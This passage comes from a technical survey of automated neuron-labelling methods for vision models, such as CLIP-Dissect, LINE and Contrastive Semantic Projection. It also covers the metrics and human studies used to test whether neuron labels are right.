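The vocabulary's contents matter more than its length. Broden's vocabulary of about 1,200 concepts did as well (0.420) as the 3,000 common words, and the 1,000 class names reached 0.975. The class names could score that high only because the names that the output neurons needed were known in advance. No such list exists for hidden neurons, and a poor list can lead to odd labels. In an example from *LINE*, CLIP-Dissect assigned "juvenile", from the common words, to a neuron that LINE's own method labelled "ptarmigan", a kind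 of grouse.

Two experiments suggest that standard lists often lack the best available label for a hidden neuron. LINE starts from ImageNet's 1,000 class names and lets a language model propose others. For 25% of the neurons on average, the language model had proposed the winning label. With only a random tenth of the starting list, that share rose to as much as 58%, while the quality of the labels fell only slightly.

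The other experiment, in *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend and colleagues, 2026), began with a much longer list, the class names of ImageNet-21k, an extended ImageNet with about 21,000 categories. The researchers then showed each neuron's exemplars to a vision-language model, a language model that also accepts images, and added the few hundred labels it suggested. They tested four labelling methods with and without these additions. With them, neurons responded about 8% more strongly, on average, to generated pictures of their labels, so even the list of 21,000 names had lacked some better-fitting labels.

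A vocabulary can also be too general. "Bird" is correct for most of the bird classifier's neurons but doesn't distinguish between them. For this classifier, La Rosa and Gilpin compared a list that included species, colours and body parts with the fixed vocabulary of a standard segmentation model, which includes "bird" but no species. They asked 100 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how many of the concepts in each description were relevant to the task. The tailored list scored 4.30 and the fixed vocabulary 2.59.

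La Rosa and Gilpin also propose improving the concept list after a first run. One neuron was described as "trade name", although its images seemed to show shops and shop windows, which were missing from the list. After they added these concepts and ran the method again, the description included them and the IoU rose. They argue that adding concepts cannot make a description less faithful, because the method will keep the old concept if the new one fits worse. This is mostly right, but their segmentation model assigns each pixel to only one concept from a group. A new concept therefore takes pixels from others in its group and changes their scores, as adding "ferry" did in the earlier SoftWPMI example.

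### The CLIP model

A general CLIP model is usually adequate for everyday photographs. A specialised one is needed when the vocabulary names differences that web captions rarely mention.

Bouanani and colleagues worked with such a case, using images of skin lesions taken to detect melanoma, a skin cancer. They used WhyLesion-CLIP, a CLIP-style model for skin images, both as the model to explain and as the source of the CLIP space. They labelled 64 features of a sparse autoencoder instead of the model's original neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a layer's output as many features, only a few of which are active for any one image. The probe images came from ISIC 2019, a collection of about 25,000 magnified photographs of benign and malignant lesions.

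The vision-language models that had suggested labels for everyday photographs tended to produce generic, non-medical labels for these images, so Bouanani and colleagues switched to a stronger model, GPT-5.2. The images were also very alike. Each exemplar was paired with an image that looked similar but activated the feature only weakly, and the average cosine similarity between exemplars and their partners was 0.96. Phrases are hard to fit when images with and without the relevant property lie so close together. A general CLIP, which has seen few such images, may separate them even less.

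The study does not measure this, however, because it has no comparison run with a general CLIP. It gives better evidence about vocabulary. The starting list contained only the dataset's eight diagnoses. GPT-5.2 suggested more labels after seeing both the exemplars and their partners, and adding these raised the correlation between labels and activations by 35% on average over the labelling methods. For one feature, several methods chose "trichoscopic close-up", which describes how the picture was taken, while another chose "longitudinal nail streaks", which describes something on the body. A specialised CLIP model therefore needs a specialised concept set too. No dermatologist assessed these labels, and Bouanani and colleagues acknowledge that experts would have to judge their practical value.

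Before relying on a general CLIP model in a new field, a user can test it on a small set of labelled images. If zero-shot classification with the phrases of interest does little better than guessing, those phrases will not be reliable labels for neurons. The user can then switch to a CLIP model for that field, as in *Mammo-CLIP Dissect*.

### Whole images or crops

CLIP-Dissect shows CLIP whole images, even when the neuron reacts to only a small part of them. This is especially a problem in early layers. Oikarinen and Weng found that the method gave the label "zebra" to a neuron that probably detects stripes, and that it missed a neuron that responds to white backgrounds. But it did recognise a neuron that responds to text, without information about where in the images the neuron was active.

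One remedy is to crop each exemplar to the active region. FALCON (Kalibhat et al., 2023) does this, then uses CLIP to match the crops with words from a large vocabulary. It also collects images that resemble the exemplars but barely activate the neuron, extracts words for them, and deletes the words that the two sets share. If the exemplars show cats in cartons and the other images show cats elsewhere, "cat" is deleted and "carton" remains.

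Bouanani and colleagues point out that deleting words removes even those that are partly right. They also report that only about 20% of single neurons met FALCON's criteria for being explainable. FALCON therefore concentrates on groups of neurons that are active together, which requires searching through many possible groups.

Describe-and-Dissect, by Bai and colleagues, uses crops in a different way and needs no concept set:

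1. A captioning model describes each crop in words.
2. A language model condenses these captions into a few candidate labels.
3. An image generator draws pictures of each candidate.
4. The pictures go through the target model, and the candidate whose pictures rank highest by activation becomes the label.

The evidence on whether crops help is mixed. In tests that measure a neuron's response to generated pictures of its label, *LINE* found that Describe-and-Dissect did worse than methods without crops, even in early layers, where crops should help most. *LINE* suggests that fragments of images are hard to recognise and so lead to vague descriptions such as "various perched creatures". But these tests compared complete methods that differ in many ways, so they cannot isolate the effect of cropping. On real photographs, labels from Describe-and-Dissect correlated better with activations than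 those from CLIP-Dissect. Crops may therefore be worth trying for a neuron whose active regions are small and easy to recognise on their own.

### One word or a longer description

Many neurons respond to a combination of things, or to several unrelated things. The simplest extension of CLIP-Dissect joins two entries from the concept set into one phrase. With 20,000 words there are 400 million ordered pairs, so Oikarinen and Weng combined only the 100 best words for each neuron, which leaves at most 10,000 pairs. They called the first results promising but found the method inconsistent and slow.

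Logical formulas are more precise. Compositional explanations describe a neuron by an expression such as "(cat AND white) OR dog", and choose the formula whose regions in the images overlap most with the neuron's active regions. Until recently this required people to outline every concept. La Rosa and Gilpin replaced the human outlines with those of an open-vocabulary segmentation model, which uses a CLIP-like model to outline whatever a user names. Their method works as follows:

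1. The user writes the concept set, divided into groups such as species, colours and body parts.
2. For each group, the segmentation model assigns every pixel of every probe image to the most fitting concept.
3. A clustering step divides the neuron's activations into five ranges, from low to high.
4. For each range, a search builds formulas of up to three concepts with AND, OR and AND NOT, and keeps the one with the highest IoU.

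A separate formula for each activation range can show that a neuron responds to different things at medium and high activation, which CLIP-Dissect's single label cannot show. The automatic outlines seem good enough. For a classifier of places probed with ADE20K, the average IoU in the highest range was 0.079 with automatic outlines and 0.070 with human ones, and the 100 raters found the two sets of descriptions equally well aligned with the images.

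However, the two kinds of outline often led to different words. In the highest range, only 56% of the concepts were the same. In one case, the human outlines gave "CD player" and the automatic ones gave "video player", probably for the same kind of device. The exact word in such a formula is therefore less certain than its general meaning.

Linear Explanations, a 2024 method by the developers of CLIP-Dissect, describes a neuron by a weighted sum. It predicts the activation on an image *x* from scores *s<sub>c</sub>*(*x*) for how strongly each concept *c* is present:

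$$A_k(x) \approx \sum_{c} w_c \, s_c(x)$$

A description from Linear Explanations might read "2 × dog + 0.5 × snow", which means that a dog raises the activation four times as much as the same amount of snow. The method fits the weights to all probe images, not only those that activate the neuron most, so weak responses count too. Bouanani and colleagues compared methods by having each give a single label. The labels from Linear Explanations correlated best with activations over the whole range, but were less good at naming what activates a neuron most.

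Longer descriptions usually fit better but are harder to use. In LINE, joining each neuron's three best labels with "and" raised the average correlation with activations on real images from 0.047 to 0.072. LINE still uses the single label as its main output, because the combined ones could be overly complicated or consist of synonyms. For a first survey of a network, one word per neuron is easier to search and compare, but a longer description is worth the effort for the few neurons that turn out to matter.

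### Turning a neuron into a vector in CLIP space

SemanticLens, which Dreyer and colleagues published in 2025, places the neuron itself in CLIP space. It averages CLIP's vectors for the neuron's *K* exemplars:

$$\vartheta = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} I_i$$

The label is the phrase whose vector is most similar to this average. With dot-product similarity, this is also the phrase with the highest mean similarity to the exemplars, because the dot product with an average equals the average of the dot products. The first term of WPMI uses the same criterion, as the previous section showed, so SemanticLens is roughly CLIP-Dissect without the correction for words that fit every neuron. But SemanticLens also gives each neuron a vector that a user can store, compare with other neurons' vectors or search with any phrase, without first choosing a concept set.

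A plain average, which SemanticLens uses, gives the hundredth exemplar as much weight as the first. CLIP-Dissect gives later exemplars less weight. When Bouanani and colleagues increased the number of exemplars from 30 to 100 in tests on ResNet-50, the neurons' average response to pictures of their labels fell by 14% for SemanticLens and by about 5% for CLIP-Dissect.

### Removing what the exemplars have in common by accident

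The average also includes whatever happens to accompany the neuron's real concept. If most exemplars of a carton neuron show a cat in a carton, their average lies close to "cat". Contrastive Semantic Projection, which Bouanani and colleagues introduced in April 2026, extends SemanticLens with the contrast idea from FALCON, but applies it to vectors instead of words. Each exemplar gets a partner: the probe image most similar to it in CLIP space among those that activate the neuron less than average. With *I*<sup>+</sup> for the exemplar's vector and *I*<sup>−</sup> for the partner's, both of length 1, the method computes

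$$v = I^{+} - \gamma\,(I^{+} \cdot I^{-})\,I^{-}$$

This removes the part of the exemplar's vector that points in the partner's direction, either completely (γ = 1) or partly. The method then sums the results for all pairs, weighted by activation, and searches for the best-fitting phrase.

Suppose that "carton" is the direction (1, 0) and "cat" is the direction (0, 1). An image of a cat in a carton might have the vector (0.6, 0.8), so its best label would be "cat". Its partner, an image of a cat on a sofa, has the vector (0, 1), and the dot product of the two image vectors is 0.8. Subtracting 0.8γ times the partner's vector from the first image's vector gives (0.6, 0) when γ = 1 and (0.6, 0.4) when γ = 0.5. In both cases the best label is now "carton".

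Nearly all the exemplars of one unit showed spiders in their webs. Other methods chose labels such as "spider", while this one chose "spider web", and the unit responded much more strongly to pictures of webs. Across four sets of units, the units responded on average 14% more strongly to pictures of this method's labels than to pictures of SemanticLens's labels, and 6% more strongly than to pictures of CLIP-Dissect's. The tests used the 200 most active units of each model, so the gain may differ for less active ones.

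The method fails when the partners share the neuron's real concept. One unit responded to elephants, and its partners were other animals from the same habitat. Full subtraction removed most of the animal-like content, so the label became "elephant tree", a plant. With γ = 0.5, the label was "African elephant".

The skin images were a more general case of the same problem. When an exemplar and its partner have a cosine similarity of 0.96, full subtraction leaves a vector of length √(1 − 0.96²) = 0.28, so most of the useful information is lost too. With γ = 0.5, the length is about 0.56. In that study, γ = 0.5 gave a correlation of 25.3%, compared with 21.6% for full subtraction and 22.9% for CLIP-Dissect. With only 64 features and standard errors of more than two points, the advantage over CLIP-Dissect could be due to chance. There is no established rule for choosing γ, but comparing labels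 at two or three values shows which ones change and so deserve less trust.

### Proposing a label and testing it in a loop

All the methods so far except Describe-and-Dissect choose a label by comparing it with existing images. LINE, from April 2026, tests each label directly on the neuron and uses the result to look for a better one. It does not use CLIP to score the labels. For each neuron, *LINE* describes this procedure:

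1. Run images of ImageNet's 1,000 classes through the target model. Put the five class names with the highest activations and five random ones on a scoreboard.
2. Generate five pictures of each and record the neuron's average activation as the score.
3. Show the scoreboard to a language model, which proposes a new concept.
4. Generate five pictures of the new concept, measure the neuron's response and add the score to the board.
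5. Repeat the last two steps ten times. Then ask the language model for a concept that sums up the three best, score it too, and return the concept with the highest score.

For one neuron in a place classifier, the search started with "pool table" (0.88), "dumbbell" (0.72) and "barbell" (0.62). The language model first proposed "parallel bars", which was already on the list, and then "flat surface", which scored only 0.11. Its third proposal, "weightlifting", scored 1.46, and no later proposal scored higher. The final summary, "table-based exercise", scored 0.66.

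In this example, after its success with "weightlifting", the language model kept proposing bars and weights, and never proposed a concept that explained why the neuron responded to pool tables. A neuron with two unrelated functions may therefore get a label for only one. A correct concept also gets a low score if the image generator draws it badly, which is a particular risk with medical or satellite images.

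The loop also takes a lot of computation. With ten starting concepts, ten proposals and a summary, it generates up to 105 pictures per neuron. Covering the 3,904 neurons that CLIP-Dissect labelled in under four minutes would take up to about 410,000 pictures, although the method can reuse pictures of a concept it has already drawn. It is better suited to a small number of neurons that a faster method has already picked out.

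### Which method for which situation

| Situation | Method | What to watch |
|---|---|---|
| First survey of thousands of neurons in a photo classifier | CLIP-Dissect | Use held-out images like the training data, and add class names and technical terms to the common words |
| Comparing neurons or searching them by phrase | SemanticLens | Keep the number of exemplars small |
| Exemplars share an object that may be incidental | Contrastive Semantic Projection | Compare several values of γ |
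| Weak responses matter, or the neuron responds to several things | Linear Explanations | The description is a list of weights |
| The position in the image matters, and the concepts are easy to outline | Open-vocabulary compositional explanations | Exact words depend on the segmentation model |
| A few important neurons, and no list seems to have the right word | LINE | High cost, and it may find only one of several functions |
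| Medical or other specialised images | CLIP-Dissect or Contrastive Semantic Projection with a CLIP model for the field | Needs a specialised vocabulary and an expert to check the labels |

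## Testing whether a neuron label is right

The methods described so far give every neuron a label, but checking whether the label is right takes a separate test. A label such as "spider web" amounts to a prediction that the neuron will respond strongly to images with spider webs and weakly to images without them. Researchers have tested such predictions in so many ways that scores from different papers are rarely comparable. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, by Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, showed that the tests in 19 studies share one form and examined which versions of it are reliable.

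### Two vectors and a metric

Their framework, NeuronEval, starts from a set of test images, a neuron *k* and a label *t*. The activation vector *a<sub>k</sub>* holds the neuron's activation on each image, like the vector *q<sub>k</sub>* in CLIP-Dissect. The concept vector *c<sub>t</sub>* holds a number from 0 to 1 for each image, which says how far the concept is present. A metric *M* turns the two vectors into a score:

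$$\text{score} = s_M(a_k, c_t)$$

The concept vector can come from an annotated dataset, from human raters (as the share who see the concept in each image) or from a vision-language model. A tester can also generate pictures from the label and count those as showing the concept. Network Dissection has the same form, but its vectors have one entry per pixel instead of one per image. Its concept vector comes from outlines drawn by people, and its metric is IoU.

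Some metrics need yes-or-no values for both the neuron and the concept. For these, the tester counts the neuron as active on a fixed share of the images, for example the 5% with the highest activations, and the concept as present where its value is at least 0.5. The test images should differ from those the labelling method used, since a label tends to fit the images it was chosen to fit better than it fits others.

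### Why approval of the top images is not enough

Perhaps the most common test is to show people the images that activate a neuron most and ask whether the label fits them. Oikarinen and Weng tested CLIP-Dissect's labels for hidden neurons this way. In NeuronEval's terms, this test measures only recall, which is one of two ways to express the overlap between neuron and concept:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{active images that show the concept}}{\text{all active images}} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\text{active images that show the concept}}{\text{all images that show the concept}}$$

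(Some papers swap the two names, because they treat the neuron as a detector for the concept, while NeuronEval uses the concept to predict the neuron.)

Measuring recall takes little work because raters only have to look at the images that activate the neuron most. For the same reason, recall can't show whether a label also fits thousands of images that leave the neuron inactive. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng illustrate this with an imaginary neuron that responds to pets. The six test images show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and the neuron is active on the first three.

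| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

All three active images show an animal, so "animal" gets perfect recall, and raters who see only these three have no reason to reject it. Precision instead favors labels that are too narrow. Both dog images activate the neuron, so "dog" gets perfect precision even though it leaves out the cat. IoU, computed here over images instead of pixels, penalizes both kinds of mistake, so only "pet" scores 1.

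A neuron's label can be too general or too specific. The label "bird" is too general for a neuron that responds only to flying birds. If a neuron responds to two unrelated things, a label that names only one of them is too specific.

### Two checks for the metrics

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* tests which metrics detect such mistakes by taking a concept that fits a neuron well and corrupting its concept vector. The missing-labels check sets each entry to 0 with probability one half, to simulate a label that is too specific. The extra-labels check simulates a label that is too general by marking random additional images as showing the concept until the number of marked images doubles. A reliable metric should give a lower score in both cases.

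Suppose a neuron is active on exactly 100 of 10,000 images, and a concept appears in exactly those 100. The formulas then give these scores:

| Metric | Correct labels | Half the labels missing | Twice as many labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Precision | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0.995 | 0.99 |
| AUC | 1 | 0.997 | 0.75 |
| IoU | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Correlation | 1 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

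Accuracy is the share of images on which neuron and concept agree. It hardly changes because they agree on at least 9,800 images that neither activate the neuron nor carry the label. AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random image with the concept activates the neuron more than a random image without it, counting a tie as half. With half the labels missing, 50 images that activate the neuron are wrongly counted as lacking the concept, but this has little effect on AUC because 9,900 other images really do lack it.

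The problem therefore arises with rare concepts. When a concept appears in more than a tenth of the images, nearly every metric detects the damage. But many neurons respond to much rarer concepts, and the features of sparse autoencoders are often rare by design.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng ran both checks on real units in eight settings, including image classifiers and language models, and on simulated neurons that matched a concept perfectly. They rescaled each metric to run from 0 to 1 and counted how often the damage lowered the score by more than 0.001. To pass, a metric's score had to fall by that much in over 90% of cases in both checks, for both real and simulated neurons. The table gives the results for real units. Its last column comes from another experiment, in which they paired neurons of known function with every label on a list and measured how well each metric ranked the right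 pairs above the wrong ones. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one about 0.

| Metric | Notices missing labels | Notices extra labels | Ranks right labels first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | 0.88 |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | 0.87 |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | 0.84 |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | 0.81 |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | 0.81 |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | 0.67 |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | 0.80 |
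| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | 0.72 |
| AUC (as defined above) | 52.8% | 100.0% | 0.76 |
| AUC with the roles reversed | 95.0% | 59.2% | 0.77 |
| Mean activation difference | 59.8% | 99.3% | 0.70 |
| Correlation on top and random images | 87.8% | 60.3% | 0.66 |
| WPMI | 95.9% | 58.8% | 0.80 |

Of the 18 metrics Oikarinen, Yan and Weng tested, only the first five in the table passed. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and it always ranks labels in the same order as IoU. AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the threshold for counting the concept as present changes. They call the result for WPMI inconclusive because it depends on the metric's settings. CLIP-Dissect chooses its labels with a version of WPMI, so a high score from CLIP-Dissect can't replace a separate test.

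Correlation fails if the tester computes it on a sample chosen to save labelling, as studies of language models often do by taking half their inputs from those with the highest activations and half at random. With 25 random images and extra labels on 1% of all images, the chance that the sample contains at least one of the extra labels is about 22%. In the simulation for concepts of this frequency, the score fell in 22.6% of trials. A tester can still include more highly activating images than a random sample would, but has to weight the results to correct for the imbalance.

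Random damage may not represent real mistakes well, so Oikarinen, Yan and Weng also replaced ImageNet classes with their parent categories in WordNet, a database of word meanings. IoU detected the change for 99.8% of neurons and recall for none, nearly the same results as with random damage.

The five passing metrics are not equally dependable. On the output neurons of a place classifier, IoU noticed missing labels for only 57% of neurons and AUPRC for 84%, compared with 99% for correlation. For hidden neurons, the experiment defined the "correct" concept as the one with the highest IoU, which may have helped IoU there. Cosine similarity has a different weakness. When the researchers added 1 to all activations of a bird classifier's concept neurons, which doesn't change what the neurons respond to, its ranking score collapsed from 0.90 to 0.04. (Those are the figures in the paper's table.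 The text gives an even larger fall.)

Correlation subtracts the mean from both vectors, so adding a constant to either doesn't change it. This makes it the best default. But passing the two checks is only a minimum requirement, and the ranking experiment mostly used output neurons, which may differ from hidden ones.

### CoSy: testing a label with generated pictures

A test on photographs needs to know which ones show the concept, and few datasets have annotations for labels such as "weightlifting" or "spider web". Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, avoided this problem by generating the pictures. Their benchmark has three steps:

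1. Give the label to a text-to-image model, usually Stable Diffusion XL, and generate a set of pictures.
2. Run these pictures and a control set of ordinary photographs through the target model, and record the neuron's activations. The control set is typically a balanced selection of validation images.
3. Compare the two sets of activations by AUC and by mean activation difference (MAD).

AUC is here the share of all pairs of a generated and a control image in which the generated one has the higher activation. MAD measures how far apart the averages are, in units of the control set's standard deviation:

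$$\mathrm{MAD} = \frac{\text{mean activation on generated images} - \text{mean activation on control images}}{\text{standard deviation on control images}}$$

Suppose two generated pictures give activations of 5 and 3, and four control photographs give 4, 1, 1 and 0. The generated picture has the higher activation in seven of the eight pairs, so AUC is 0.875. The averages are 4 and 1.5, and the standard deviation of the control activations is 1.73, so MAD is 1.44. If the generated pictures had given 50 and 30, AUC would reach its maximum of 1, but MAD would rise to about 22. MAD can therefore distinguish between two labels that both have an AUC near 1.

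The benchmark only works if a classifier responds to generated pictures much as it does to photographs. Kopf and colleagues compared the two for 50 classes in each of four ImageNet models. The output neurons responded slightly more to the generated pictures, but the two sets of responses overlapped strongly. The wording of the prompt also matters, since asking for a close-up suited objects and a plain "photo of" suited scenes.

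They then scored output neurons with their true class names and with randomly chosen ones. For ResNet-18, the true names had an average AUC of 0.98 and the random names 0.47. The MAD values were 6.46 for the true names and −0.11 for the random ones.

CoSy can therefore tell a right label from a random one, but it is much worse at telling a right label from one that is too specific. If the pets neuron were labeled "dog", all the generated pictures would show dogs, and the neuron would respond to them as strongly as to pictures of pets in general. This is why AUC and MAD both fail the missing-labels check.

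Oikarinen, Yan and Weng point out that a test of this design would have difficulty using stricter metrics. Some of the control photographs will also show the concept, but the test counts them all as lacking it. Its concept vector is therefore missing some positive labels, and a metric sensitive to missing labels would give correct descriptions lower scores. They suggest having a second model judge which images show the concept, or combining the test with one that can detect overly specific descriptions.

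### The 2026 comparison by LINE

*LINE* reports results from both kinds of test. It compares its own method, which searches for labels by generating pictures and measuring the neuron's response, with CLIP-Dissect, INVERT and Describe-and-Dissect. INVERT uses annotated images to find the concept that a neuron's activation separates best from everything else, as measured by AUC. The comparison uses the two CoSy scores, computed for 100 neurons in each model.

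They also computed a correlation on real photographs. SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, scored every validation image for its similarity to the label, and the correlation compares these scores with the neuron's activations. The results for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet were:

| Method | AUC | MAD | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LINE | 0.97 | 5.28 | 0.081 |
| INVERT | 0.88 | 2.81 | 0.048 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.87 | 3.56 | 0.033 |
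| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.85 | 3.40 | 0.066 |

The original table prints the correlations multiplied by ten, so LINE's correlation of 0.081 appears as 0.81, which is easy to misread as a very good result.

The methods started with different vocabularies. LINE and INVERT used ImageNet's class names, while CLIP-Dissect used its 20,000 common words. Kopf and colleagues had added the class names to CLIP-Dissect's list in their comparison, which improved its scores. LINE's developers removed them to test CLIP-Dissect in its original form, so it can do better than these scores suggest.

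Describe-and-Dissect's published code has a bug in the part that crops images for vision transformers, and its AUC on the two transformers in the comparison was only 0.64 and 0.62. LINE's developers doubt that fixing the bug would close the gap, since the method also trailed LINE on the ResNets. Still, the transformer scores are weak evidence about the method itself, and they lower its overall averages. On the four ResNets alone, Describe-and-Dissect's average correlation was 0.058, compared with 0.056 for LINE, 0.033 for INVERT and 0.032 for CLIP-Dissect. LINE's overall lead in correlation (0.047 to 0.041) therefore depends on the models affected by the bug.

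### High AUC and low correlation

The same label can have a nearly perfect AUC of 0.97 and a correlation of only 0.081. AUC compares typical pictures of the concept with ordinary photographs, while the correlation covers the whole validation set, where almost no image shows the concept and the neuron's activation varies even among images without it.

A correlation can be low just because the concept is rare. Suppose a concept appears in 50 of 50,000 photographs, as each ImageNet class does in the validation set, and the neuron's activation averages three standard deviations higher on those 50 than on the rest, with both groups following bell curves of the same width. AUC is then 0.98, but the correlation is only 0.09 even if the concept vector is perfectly correct, because the difference between 50 images and the rest explains little of the variation among all 50,000.

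This does not account for the whole gap. LINE's labels had an average MAD of 5.28 on this ResNet-50. In the same calculation, a difference of that size would allow a correlation of about 0.16, twice the measured value. Part of the shortfall may come from SigLIP, whose scores also vary among images that lack the concept. Generated pictures may also be more typical of the concept than most photographs, or the labels may describe only part of what the neurons respond to.

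Some evidence supports this last explanation. Joining each neuron's three best LINE labels with "and" raised the average correlation over all models by half (see the previous section), but raised AUC only from 0.95 to 0.96. Single labels apparently leave out a good deal that AUC doesn't measure.

The correlations are therefore more useful for comparing labels of the same neuron than for judging how good a single label is. They would be easier to interpret if the table also included the correlations of random labels.

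### Does the test favour a method that searches with generated pictures?

LINE and CoSy both use Stable Diffusion XL, so LINE might find labels that suit the quirks of this generator. The LINE paper tested this by switching LINE's generator to FLUX.1 and leaving CoSy unchanged. Over all models, AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.93 and MAD from 3.71 to 3.41, while the correlation stayed almost the same (0.047 and 0.046). The shared generator therefore gives LINE a small advantage. Even with FLUX.1, LINE's AUC was well above the 0.84 of CLIP-Dissect, the best of the other methods.

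The shared objective matters more because, even with a different generator, LINE keeps the label whose generated pictures activate the neuron most, and CoSy then gives high scores to labels whose generated pictures activate the neuron strongly. *LINE* also reports scores for a version that skips the iterative search and takes the best label from the initial list of class names. The full search raised the average AUC from 0.90 to 0.95 but the correlation only from 0.045 to 0.047. On three of the six models, the version without the search had the higher correlation.

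LINE acknowledges that AUC and MAD are only weakly related to correlation across neurons, and suggests that future versions could search for labels that do well on stricter metrics. The extra steps clearly find labels that activate the neuron more strongly, but there is little evidence so far that these labels better describe its behaviour over the full range of images.

The correlation is not an entirely independent test either, because LINE uses ImageNet's validation photographs to choose the class names it starts from, and the correlation for the ImageNet models uses the same photographs. On the two models trained on Places365, where the test photographs were different, Describe-and-Dissect had a higher correlation than LINE (0.064 to 0.051 and 0.057 to 0.036).

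### Removing the concept from an image

When a photograph contains both a cat and a carton, for example, a correlation can't show which one activates the neuron. A more direct test is to remove the object named in the label and see whether the activation falls.

*LINE* describes such a test on photographs from Places365. The developers took images that strongly activate a neuron and asked an image-editing model, Qwen-Image-Edit, to remove the object named in the label. They then ran both versions of each image through the ResNet-50. Removing a volcano reduced the activation of the neuron labelled "volcano" to almost zero, and removing a steam train did the same for the "steam train" neuron. Removing or altering a barometer also lowered the activation of the "barometer" neuron, but by less.

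These are selected examples from neurons strongly linked to their labels, and the developers give no average over many neurons. They also report that, for one neuron, the editing model did not completely remove the object in two of the images. For another, it changed unrelated features, and one of six edits raised the activation. The edited images sometimes had a different resolution from the originals, which can lower the activation by itself.

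A control edit would help to separate these causes. The tester could have the same model remove another object of similar size from the same photograph. If the activation falls just as much, the drop comes from the editing rather than the missing concept. Such an edit can also test a rival label. If the activation stays high when the cat is removed but falls when the carton is removed, the label should be "carton".

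The test shows that an object contributes to the activation in certain images. It doesn't show that the neuron responds to that object in every image or only to that object, so the test can supplement but not replace a correlation over many images.

### A procedure for testing labels

Bouanani and colleagues combine the two main kinds of test on held-out images. They measure the neuron's response to generated pictures of its label, compare it with the response to random images by AUC, and compute the correlation with SigLIP's scores on real photographs. Together with the checks above, this suggests the following procedure:

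1. **Set test images aside.** Choose them before labelling, from the same kind of data as the target model's training images, and include enough examples of rare concepts.
2. **Decide where each concept is present.** Use existing annotations if there are any. Otherwise, score the images with a vision-language model other than the one that chose the labels, and check some of its scores by eye.
3. **Compute the correlation over all test images.** AUPRC, F1 or IoU can serve as a second opinion. Don't rely on recall, AUC or MAD alone.
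4. **Score random labels as well.** Give each neuron the labels of other neurons in its layer and compute the same metric. If the neuron's own label does not clearly beat them, the test offers no support for it. Some of the borrowed labels may be partly right, since several neurons can respond to similar things.
5. **Try a broader and a narrower label.** For "pet", these could be "animal" and "dog". Random labels are easy to beat, so this comparison is the harder one.
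6. **Edit images for the neurons that matter most.** Remove the named object, make a control edit, and inspect the results.

Asking human raters to judge the whole test set is expensive, and most of the images will not show the concept. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng suggest a cheaper method, which estimates recall from raters' judgments of the neuron's top images and precision from generated pictures of the label. Suppose raters find the concept in 18 of a neuron's 20 top images, and 30 of 50 generated pictures activate the neuron above the chosen threshold. Recall is then 0.9, precision is 0.6 and F1 is 0.72. The raters' judgments can reveal that a label is too specific, and the generated pictures can reveal that it is too general.

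## What neuron labels capture and what they miss

Hidden neurons have no class names to check a label against, so Oikarinen and Weng asked people to judge CLIP-Dissect's labels. They ran two studies, both on randomly chosen neurons from five layers of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and a ResNet-18 trained on Places365.

### Human ratings by layer

In the first study, two raters judged 50 neurons per layer, 500 in total. For each neuron, they decided whether the label matched the ten images that activated it most. A "yes" (most of the ten fit) counted as 1, a "maybe" (around half fit, or the label was too generic or slightly off) as 0.5, and a "no" as 0. The average score was 0.655. The raters gave the same answer for 68.4% of the neurons, and one said "yes" while the other said "no" for only 2.4%.

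In the second study, three crowd workers rated their agreement with each neuron's label on a scale from 1 to 5. The study covered up to 200 neurons per layer. The average rating was 3.57, between "neutral" and "agree".

| Layer | ResNet-18, two raters (0 to 1) | ResNet-50, two raters (0 to 1) | ResNet-18, crowd (1 to 5) | ResNet-50, crowd (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 0.805 | 0.815 | 3.83 | 3.90 |
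| Block 1 | 0.635 | 0.670 | 3.58 | 3.48 |
| Block 2 | 0.635 | 0.550 | 3.56 | 3.41 |
| Block 3 | 0.410 | 0.640 | 3.33 | 3.38 |
| Block 4 (last hidden) | 0.695 | 0.695 | 3.71 | 3.50 |

As a control, workers also rated random words from the concept set for ten neurons per layer. These words averaged 2.61, although a random word should score close to 1. Some workers were evidently lenient or careless, so the gap of about one point between real and random labels is more informative than the real labels' score of 3.57. A later crowd study had a similar problem. In *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, which introduced Describe-and-Dissect, Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024) discarded about a quarter of the responses because the label a worker chose as best was not among those they had rated highest. In that study, CLIP-Dissect's labels scored 3.67 on ResNet-50 and 3.52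 on ResNet-18, while Describe-and-Dissect's longer phrases scored 4.15 and 4.14. Workers in all these studies saw only the top images, which gave labels that are too general an advantage.

Descriptions written by people are no more reliable as a standard for judging labels. Bai and colleagues compared labels for 103 neurons of a ResNet-152 with the human descriptions collected for MILAN. On average, the single label "depictions", applied to every neuron, was closer to the human descriptions than the labels from CLIP-Dissect, MILAN or Describe-and-Dissect were.

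In both of Oikarinen and Weng's studies, the first convolution scored highest and the middle layers lowest. They explain that very early and very late neurons correspond to clear low-level or high-level concepts. Many neurons in the first convolution respond to a colour or a simple pattern, for which English has a common word. A neuron in the middle may respond to a combination of shape and texture that no single word covers. In the last block, many neurons already resemble the classes. Oikarinen and Weng compared the roughly two million weights between this block and ResNet-50's output neurons with the similarity in meaning between each hidden neuron's label and the class name. The correlation was 0.12 over all weights and 0.26 over the 50,000 highest, so neurons that strongly support a class tend to have labels close to its name.

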